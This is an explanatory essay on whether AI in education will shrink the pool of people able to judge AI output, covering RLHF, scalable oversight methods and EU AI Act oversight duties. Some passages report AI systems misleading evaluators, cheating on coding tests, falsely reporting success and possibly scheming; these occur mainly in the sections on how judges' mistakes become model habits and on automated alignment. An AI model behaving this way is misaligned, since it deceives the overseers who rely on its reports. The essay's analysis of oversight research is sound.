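# Will education under AI produce fewer people able to evaluate AI output?

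## What does evaluating AI output involve, and why might education affect it?

Companies that build AI language models rely on evaluators, people whose judgement of AI output helps to train, test or approve an AI system. Earlier students practised telling good work from bad by writing and solving problems, but students can now hand much of that work to AI. Some researchers therefore worry that education will produce fewer people able to work as evaluators.

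Suppose an evaluator has to choose between two fluent, well-organised AI-written essays on why Christopher Columbus struggled to find backers for his voyage. One says that scholars of the day believed the Earth was flat. The other says that scholars knew the Earth was round and objected that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. The flat-Earth story is a myth, and the first essay's whole argument depends on it.

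To choose the better essay, the evaluator must know the history, or know enough to find the claim suspicious and look it up. They must also recognize how serious the error is, since a wrong sailing date would be a minor flaw but a wrong explanation ruins the essay. And they must judge whether an essay is sound separately from how well it is written, because the flat-Earth essay may have the livelier prose. Someone who can do none of this can still pick one of the two essays, and their choice enters the data in the same form as a historian's.

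### From a choice to a model's behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such choices to train a model called InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, which the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much the contractors would prefer it. Finally, they adjusted the language model to raise its scores. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' judgement shaped the model through the reward model's scores for answers that no contractor had read.

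The method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on comparisons partly because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual statistical model gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

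P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. Liu and colleagues give an example pair of answers about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The evaluator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. But it was also longer and more careful in tone, and the recorded choice does not show which of these qualities led the evaluator to choose it.

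Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose 100 evaluators compare the Columbus essays. Those who recognise the myth all choose the sound essay, and three-quarters of the rest choose the essay repeating the myth because it reads better. If 40 recognise the myth, the sound essay wins by 55 votes to 45, and the formula gives it a score about 0.2 higher than the other essay's. If only 20 recognise it, and the evaluators are just as careful and honest, the essay repeating the myth wins by 60 to 40 and scores about 0.4 higher. The result switches when the share who recognise the myth drops below one third.

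A single pair has little effect on a large model. The damage comes from errors that many evaluators share, because a reward model scores answers by their general features. If evaluators repeatedly prefer polish to accuracy, the fitted model gives weight to polish in every answer it scores later. Liu and colleagues warn that a language model in training may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits this exploitation but doesn't correct the mistaken scores.

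### Where human judgement still decides

Some tasks are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or code with adequate tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training models by reinforcement learning, advises developers to make tasks verifiable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery. The book acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be scored this way.

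A fuzzy task has no mechanical check, so somebody has to judge the quality of the result. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives aesthetics and creativity as examples of what programs cannot verify. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful definition, which is not limited to matters of taste. It describes fuzzy tasks as lacking clear criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree about them, though an answer can still be wrong. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper calls others hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them goes wrong in systematic ways. The worry about education applies to work that schooling helps people judge, such as deciding whether an essay's evidence supports its conclusion.

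Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors grade the models after training, and the graders preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the preference was not limited to the people who had supplied the data. The result does not show whether either group would have caught a falsehood that both found plausible.

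Deciding whether to release a system takes more specialised judgement. Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely it is that a new system is not pursuing a hidden goal. People have to judge whether the experiments behind the estimate measured the right thing and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. After release, users do most of the checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report, and observes that catching errors depends on the overseer's ability to identify them. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, also approve some of those steps along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that developers may treat these approvals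 as signs of success when they retrain the system. If they do, a tired user who approves a confident but wrong plan unintentionally supplies training data that marks the plan as a success.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean merely covering a large number of outputs. They built an AI system that checks facts in AI-written sentences, but they still needed skilled people to measure its accuracy, which they did by comparing its verdicts with labels from high-quality human raters.

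### How the skill might fail to form

Education researchers call the skill of evaluating work "evaluative judgement". *Developing evaluative judgement* (2018) defines it as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others, and argues that higher education should aim to develop it. Students use this capability when they revise a draft.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. It can help learning. For example, a student who lets software format a bibliography has more attention left for the argument. Offloading becomes a problem when the student would have learned by doing the work.

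AI can leave people without a skill in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Failure to acquire means never forming the skill, because AI did the work that would have developed it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls failure to acquire "never-skilling" and adds a further risk, "mis-skilling", in which a person learns the AI's errors as if they were correct. Researchers can measure deskilling by testing an experienced doctor before and after a year of working with AI. A student who never learned to weigh evidence has no earlier skill level to compare against, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI, and such groups are becoming hard to find.

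The underlying idea goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge described industrial plants and aircraft where automatic systems did the routine work while a human operator watched for faults and took over in an emergency. She noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. She argued that people develop the knowledge needed to handle unusual situations only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that classroom teaching without practical exercises would leave them with little that they understood or remembered. She also reported a concern that automated plants at the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

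Bainbridge's argument was about control rooms, and only part of it applies to evaluating essays. Her operators had to react within minutes and stay alert while almost nothing happened, whereas a person comparing two essays has time to think and look things up. Her account of how people acquire knowledge applies better, since the historian who recognises the flat-Earth myth also acquired that knowledge somewhere. Her proposed remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. She suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

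The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026), an article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, restates the idea for present-day AI. It argues that people become competent to oversee a system by practicing the work that the system now does for them. Its main example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and drafts none. The author suggests that the lawyer at some point loses the feel for what a contract has left out. The example is plausible, but the article's experimental evidence comes from flight simulators, where pilots failed to catch the errors of automated systems. Those studies concern misplaced trust in a machine, which can occur even when pilots have lost none of their skills.

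### The argument as a chain of claims

Applied to education, the worry breaks down into five claims:

1. Overseeing AI requires people who are skilled at judging its output.
2. People acquire that skill largely by doing the kind of work they later judge.
3. AI reduces how much of this work students do.
4. As a result, fewer skilled judges emerge from education.
5. Nothing else makes up for them.

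Evidence can support or undermine each claim, and the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Developers might make so many tasks verifiable that fewer skilled judges are needed. The ability to judge work might depend less on practice in producing it than the argument assumes; many good film critics have never directed a film. Universities might preserve writing practice by moving it into supervised rooms. Students might also gain as much from critiquing AI drafts as they lose by drafting less, in which case the supply of judges would not fall.

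Replacement could also be deliberate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recommends that curricula teach students to check AI output directly, with known right answers, time pressure and feedback, and that people regularly practise without AI any skill they want to keep, as pilots do with manual flying. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will simply adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which demands far more attention. This reply is persuasive for agents but much less so for an evaluator comparing two finished essays, which is fairly similar to reading search results.

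The claims are also matters of degree. If AI removed half of students' writing practice, and practice accounted for half of their skill in judging, they would lose roughly a quarter of that skill. Deskilling among working professionals is outside this chain of claims, and it could reduce the number of capable evaluators even if schools and universities changed nothing.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

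"Fewer people able to evaluate AI output" could mean that the population's average skill falls, that fewer people are above some expert threshold, or that fewer such people are available for evaluation work, and each of these can happen without the others.

Suppose graduates' skill at judging AI output follows a bell curve, and those at least two standard deviations above the average count as experts. A million graduates would then include about 22,800 experts. If AI lowered everyone's skill by a fifth of a standard deviation, a drop that might barely show in test results, only about 13,900 would meet that standard, a loss of nearly 40%. But if the average fell by the same amount while the spread widened by a tenth, because keen students used AI to learn more and others used it to avoid learning, the number of experts would stay at about 22,800. Average scores alone therefore can't show whether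 the number of experts has fallen.

Whether experts are available to evaluate AI output depends on other factors, such as pay, competing jobs and whether they find the work worth doing. A country could train as many historians as ever and have none willing to compare AI essays. Higher fees could draw in more evaluators even as the total number of experts fell.

Whether average skill or the number of highly skilled people matters more depends on the kind of oversight. OpenAI needed only 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and a large country could find 40 capable people even after a steep decline in average skill. Safety assessments require rare expertise, so the number of people who have it matters most. When millions of workers approve the actions of AI agents in their own jobs, average competence matters most.

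The number of experts would stay high for some time after education stopped producing enough of them, because most experts now working learned their trade before AI could write a passable essay. If careers last 40 years and the intake of new experts halved tomorrow, the total would shrink by only about 1.25% of its present size each year.

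## What do oversight methods assume about the people who judge?

Having many older experts helps only if oversight needs their skills. Researchers have proposed several ways of supervising AI, and these require very different things of the person who judges. In one, the judge takes a quick look at a video clip, while in another the judge has to decide whether an experiment provides any evidence about a system's safety.

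### Judging a whole answer

Learning from human preferences, the method OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, began with tasks that almost anyone could judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and had them pick the clip closer to the desired behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour and only required the evaluator to recognise a backflip.

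Even so, evaluators could be fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by drawing thick lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More skill would not have helped the evaluators much, because the problem was their view of the scene.

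The method needs few people, and how skilled they must be depends entirely on the task. It assumes that an evaluator comparing two results can usually tell which is better, and it records a guess the same way as an informed choice.

### Dividing a judgement into easier ones

Three proposals from 2018 deal with tasks where looking at the result isn't enough.

*Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI helpers and then use them to evaluate a harder task. In one example, a user wants an AI system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user trains helpers to summarise the plot, check the spelling or assess how the characters develop, and judges the novel using their reports. If a helper's work is also too hard to judge, the user trains more helpers to evaluate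 it.

The proposal explicitly assumes that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. A user judging a novel therefore doesn't have to be a novelist, but does have to notice when a plot summary is unfaithful and decide how much weak characters matter in a well-plotted book. Each helper also needs its own training data. If the novel-writing model and five helpers each needed 30,000 comparisons, people would have to make 180,000, though the comparisons about spelling would require little skill.

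In iterated amplification, described in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the person's main job is to ask good questions. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. A second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions, so a few people may be enough.

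These people need to know what to ask, even if they don't know the answer. Someone checking the essay on Columbus might ask how far he thought Asia was and who turned him down. But unless they already doubt the flat-Earth story, they may never ask whether scholars of the time believed it. The paper's experiments can't show how often people would miss such questions, because the problems were simple algorithmic ones and a program divided them.

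Debate relies on the AI systems to find the right question. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems argue for different answers while a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. In one of their examples, the systems recommend different holidays. One objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. The user has to settle only this last point. Their central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

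They supported this hope with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. In this result, the judge is a computer that can only do quick checks. If one adviser offers it a proof, it can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two ideal debaters argue before it, it can settle the problems in PSPACE, which contains NP and is believed to be much larger. Unlike a human judge, this computer never makes a mistake in its checks.

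Bowkis and colleagues point out that all three proposals assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Even small error rates can make the final verdict unreliable. Suppose a verdict depends on 20 judgements and is right only if all of them are. If people get each one right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the verdict is right 82% of the time. At 95%, it is right only 36% of the time. Debate avoids this compounding of errors because the judge settles only one disputed point. However, training rewards a debater for steering the dispute towards points that judges tend to get wrong.

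### Finding good judges, and checking them

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that the success of debate depends partly on facts about people, such as how well they judge, that machine-learning research cannot establish. They proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers could study these questions before AI systems can debate well.

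Their questions about judges are still a good list of what oversight methods assume. They asked how well a randomly chosen person would judge without training, and whether researchers could pick out the better judges. Researchers might filter judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or known experts. They warned that good filters might not exist and that a filter could bias the choice of judges. They also asked whether people would judge better after practice, training in analysing arguments, or work to reduce their biases.

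Irving and Askell also ask whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which matters particularly for education. If it does, a small group of good general reasoners could oversee AI in many fields. Otherwise, each field needs its own judges, and good chemistry teaching would not make up for a decline in history teaching. Irving and Askell had a further reason to care, because judges will eventually face questions with no independent answer to check against, and developers can trust them on those questions only if skill shown on checkable ones transfers.

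Sandwiching tests an oversight method while independent answers still exist to check it against. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which an AI model could outperform ordinary people but not experts, so the model sits between the two. Non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model by any method except asking an expert, and the researchers score the results against expert judgement. For medical advice, members of the public would work with the model and doctors would mark the answers.

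An oversight method that passes the test would let non-experts do work that previously took experts, which would weaken the worry about education. But the test needs experts, because researchers could not otherwise tell whether the non-experts had found good answers or merely persuasive ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version that needed no experts on hand, because it used multiple-choice questions for which people with the relevant knowledge had already written answer keys.

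The number of experts matters less here than in everyday oversight, because a small panel can mark a test that represents millions of later uses. But the panel must be right, and developers need a new one whenever they move to a new field or the models' mistakes change. Bowkis and colleagues suggest the same design for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. As an alternative that depends less on a panel, they suggest giving models research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended, then checking the models' answers against the published results.

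### How a judge's mistake becomes a model's habit

Training not only copies evaluators' mistakes but also favours the kinds of error they miss. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in every 100 answers, 20 of them clumsy and 10 polished. If evaluators miss 10% of the clumsy errors and 70% of the polished ones, they miss 9 in total. Training therefore penalises clumsy errors far more often. Suppose the model then makes 5 clumsy errors and 15 polished ones per 100 answers. It makes a third fewer errors overall, but evaluators now miss 11 of them, and the share they miss rises from 30% to 55%.

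*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about long passages and solved programming problems. Paid evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers checked their decisions against known answers.

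Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

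Three minutes is very little time to check a claim about a long passage, and evaluators with an hour would surely have caught more errors. The models were also small and are now long out of date. The study did not compare skilled evaluators with unskilled ones, so it doesn't show how much worse the effect becomes as skill falls. It does support the mechanism, though. If training favours the errors that evaluators miss, it can favour more kinds of error when evaluators are less capable.

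Later models also present failed work as finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026 that used coding tasks with no possible solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also do not show that human evaluators were the cause, since developers also train coding models against automatic tests, which a model can learn to pass without doing the job. Bowkis and colleagues write that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they expect this to become harder as models take on work that is harder to check.

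### When good judges may not be enough

That expectation is central to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which Irving co-wrote. It examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. The authors assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, but argue that the plan could still lead people to release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe.

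Much of the difficulty comes from having to use indirect evidence. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real system, and they can judge this wrongly even when every experiment is sound.

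They can also make mistakes when they combine the evidence. The paper describes a hypothetical case of ten studies, each suggesting that a new system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the system is safe start at even and each study doubles them. If the studies are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. A reviewer could check each study competently and still miss this, because the weakness lies in what the studies have in common.

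Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why human reviewers may find errors harder to spot in AI research than in human research. After training on human approval, a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers miss, as in the Wen experiment. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may be impossible for people to understand.

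Scientists have often made bad judgements and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. The authors doubt that alignment research can rely on the same kind of correction, because researchers might discover a mistake only after a dangerous system is in use.

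They do consider improving the judges by selecting and training them more carefully, designing displays that point to the decisions that matter, or using structured group methods such as the Delphi method, which a 1962 RAND Corporation paper applied to panels of experts. But they expect these measures to fall short because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". They see more promise in developing better forms of scalable oversight, or in training agents on tasks that people can judge and learning to predict how far the resulting skill carries over to harder ones.

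If the best living experts would misjudge a safety assessment, a decline in the next generation's skill is not the main danger for that task. But both routes depend on skilled people. Dividing a safety assessment into parts still leaves fuzzy tasks, such as deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. The authors say that dividing helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, which they call an open question. Predicting how skill carries over also requires someone to check the prediction.

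The paper reports no new measurements. It doesn't estimate how often experts misjudge alignment research, or how much better a carefully selected and trained panel would do. It argues persuasively that human judgement has limits. It also predicts that better judges would probably not be enough, but the experiments it proposes, in which non-experts work with different kinds of help, could prove that prediction wrong.

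### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also assumes that capable overseers exist. It requires providers, which develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers, which use these systems in their work, have to find the overseers. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For most systems, the article sets no standard of skill for the overseers. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match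 before anyone acts on it.

The general requirement for competence is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, under which deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define "necessary", which presumably depends on the task. A hospital would need someone who can read a scan, and an employer someone who can assess a job applicant.

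In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The competence requirement survived intact, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, confirms. But the amendment postponed it. The new dates appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation:

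| Type of high-risk system | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Neither article is therefore binding yet. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit the design duty in Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection, but this power does not cover Article 26.

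The amendment weakened a related duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Under the new text, they need only take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome, especially for small companies.

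More detailed rules may still define competence. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that these bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Neither article covers the evaluators whose preferences train a language model, so neither limits whom a developer can hire for that work. Yet these evaluators' choices may affect far more people than the decisions of an overseer at one hospital.

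### Measuring the overseer, or assuming one

A deployer that wants to know whether its overseers are good enough can test them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out a method for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent. The authors work mainly at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. In the simplest version, the company accepts the agent's work when the agent reports high confidence and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

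R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

Suppose the company accepts 60% of cases without review and the agent gets 85% of these right. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, overall reliability is 87%. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, it falls to 79%, although the agent hasn't changed. For overall reliability to reach 85%, the reviewers must be right at least 85% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this minimum, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, so that others can check whether the real reviewers meet it.

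The method also lets a company assume a value for h without measuring it, but the conclusion then holds only if that value is correct. A reviewer's usual success rate may be a poor guide to h, because the cases sent for review are often the hardest. If reviewers' training weakens over a decade, a value measured at the start would also become too high.

The number of reviewers needed depends partly on how well an agent's confidence predicts its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability would require people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Confidence that better predicts mistakes could therefore reduce the demand for reviewers by about a quarter, though the remaining reviewers would still have to be good at the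 difficult cases.

### Where the next judges would come from

The 2018 proposals describe what a judge does and assume that judges will be available. Irving and Askell went further by asking how to select and train judges, but they were concerned with improving people who could already take part in an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues also mention selection and training, but they don't ask who will be available to select. These were reasonable choices for testing whether a method could work at all, but a method that succeeds with today's experts could still fail later if too few qualified people replace them.

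The AI Act gives deployers some reason to pay for training new overseers, because they can't lawfully use a high-risk system without competent ones. But it also gives them a reason to hire people someone else has trained, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone to maintain the overall supply. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation calls it crucial to develop AI literacy, starting in education and continuing through life, and mentions a literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. But an overseer usually needs to know a subject such as medicine or history as well as how AI systems tend to fail.

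Gaube and colleagues come closest to addressing the supply of people able to judge AI output. In their framework for human oversight, spotting an AI error requires noticing a relevant sign and interpreting it correctly, and experience and training are among the things that affect interpretation. They warn that relying on AI may erode overseers' skills, and that people may have less reason to develop expertise as systems improve. They call for deliberate investment in training and in maintaining skills over the long term. They don't say who should pay or which skills should come first, and they list how to sustain oversight expertise as an open research question.

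## How much better are experts than novices at judging AI output?

A shortage of experts weakens oversight only if experts judge AI output better than other people do. Researchers could measure this gap by giving experts and novices the same AI answers and checking their judgments against an answer key, but hardly any have done exactly that. The largest study compared the two groups on literary prose, which has no answer key, and most studies with an answer key tested only one group.

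### Trained and general readers of the same prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in prose passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions, including 20 samples of the imitated author's work, to three AI models that have since been superseded (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

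The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage on the same content and asked readers which was better written, without saying where either came from. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. The two groups made 10,920 comparisons across this experiment and a second one with retrained models.

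The study reports preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds ratio divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so 1 means no preference and anything lower favours the human writers. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

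The squaring makes preferences look more extreme than they are. For writing quality, the trained readers' odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, while the general readers' odds ratio of 1.82 means they chose it about 57% of the time. Under the formula that reward models use, the trained readers' choices would give AI passages a score about 1.0 lower than human ones, and the general readers' choices would give them a score about 0.3 higher.

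The groups also differed in how far their members agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' κ (kappa), which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On quality, κ was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If two readers would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement in about 70% and 54% of comparisons. General readers thus preferred AI prose only slightly on average, and they agreed with one another little more often than chance would produce. A *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite found a similarly slight preference, with 54% of more than 86,000 readers choosing the AI text.

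Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave for their judgements. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's perspective or the effect of an image. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the complaint would be a mistake if the reader were judging likeness to his style, though it is defensible as a judgement of quality.

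Some of the gap may have causes other than skill. Trained readers earned $75 for every ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the trained readers may have taken more care, though the researchers excluded general readers who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. A harder problem is that trained readers may have favoured what their programmes taught them to value, since they were judging passages by people from the same kind of programme.

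### When AI prose loses its habits

Perhaps the trained readers were only reacting to habits of AI prose that developers could remove, such as clichés. If so, their advantage would disappear as models improved, regardless of how education changed.

In their second experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, training it on the author's complete works except the passage it would later imitate. Each version learned to turn a description of a passage's content into prose like the author's.

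The trained readers' preference reversed, and they now chose the AI passage about 58% of the time for quality (an odds ratio of 1.87) and 74% of the time for likeness to the author (an odds ratio of 8.16). General readers already leaned toward the AI passages and now did so more strongly, choosing them about 70% of the time for quality (an odds ratio of 5.42).

The researchers also ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It flagged 97% of the passages from the original models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. Among the original models' passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-written. This link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the original link, and three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%.

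*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* presents the gap between trained and general readers as nearly closing after the models were fine-tuned. It uses the majority vote among the readers of each pair. With the original models, trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. With the fine-tuned models, the gap was 6.7 points.

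That result is not an independent replication. The paper's 28 trained and 131 general readers, and their levels of agreement, match those in the first version of the main study, which later expanded to 516 general readers. The result also rests on only 90 pairs of passages, so the true gap could be anything from zero to about 20 points. The larger sample points to a gap of about 12 points between individual readers' choices, with general readers still favoring AI prose more than trained readers do.

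The share of votes for human writing measures skill only if the human writing is better. If the fine-tuned model wrote the better passage in half the pairs, a perfect judge would choose AI half the time. Agreement between readers is a more useful clue. Trained readers' agreement on quality (κ) rose from 0.41 to 0.67, when it should have fallen towards zero if they could no longer tell good passages from bad ones. Among the original 131 general readers, κ was 0.07.

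Trained readers evidently still saw clear differences in quality, but these differences no longer matched whether a human or AI had written the text. Many of the 21 writers interviewed later had lost confidence in their judgement, and one was "pretty horrified" to have taken AI text for human. But an evaluator only needs to know how good a passage is, not who wrote it. The objection therefore explains much of the trained readers' preference for human prose, but it doesn't show that they lost their ability to judge quality.

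### Answering a question and judging an answer

Factual work allows a stricter test because judgments can be checked against correct answers. The best-known comparison of experts and non-experts comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they had unlimited web access and spent an average of over half an hour on each question. Guessing would have produced a score of 25%. The question writers chose problems that a web search would not solve, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

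These people were answering questions, which is a different task from judging someone else's answer. When an answer includes its reasoning, the judge can check that reasoning, but a confident argument can also mislead the judge.

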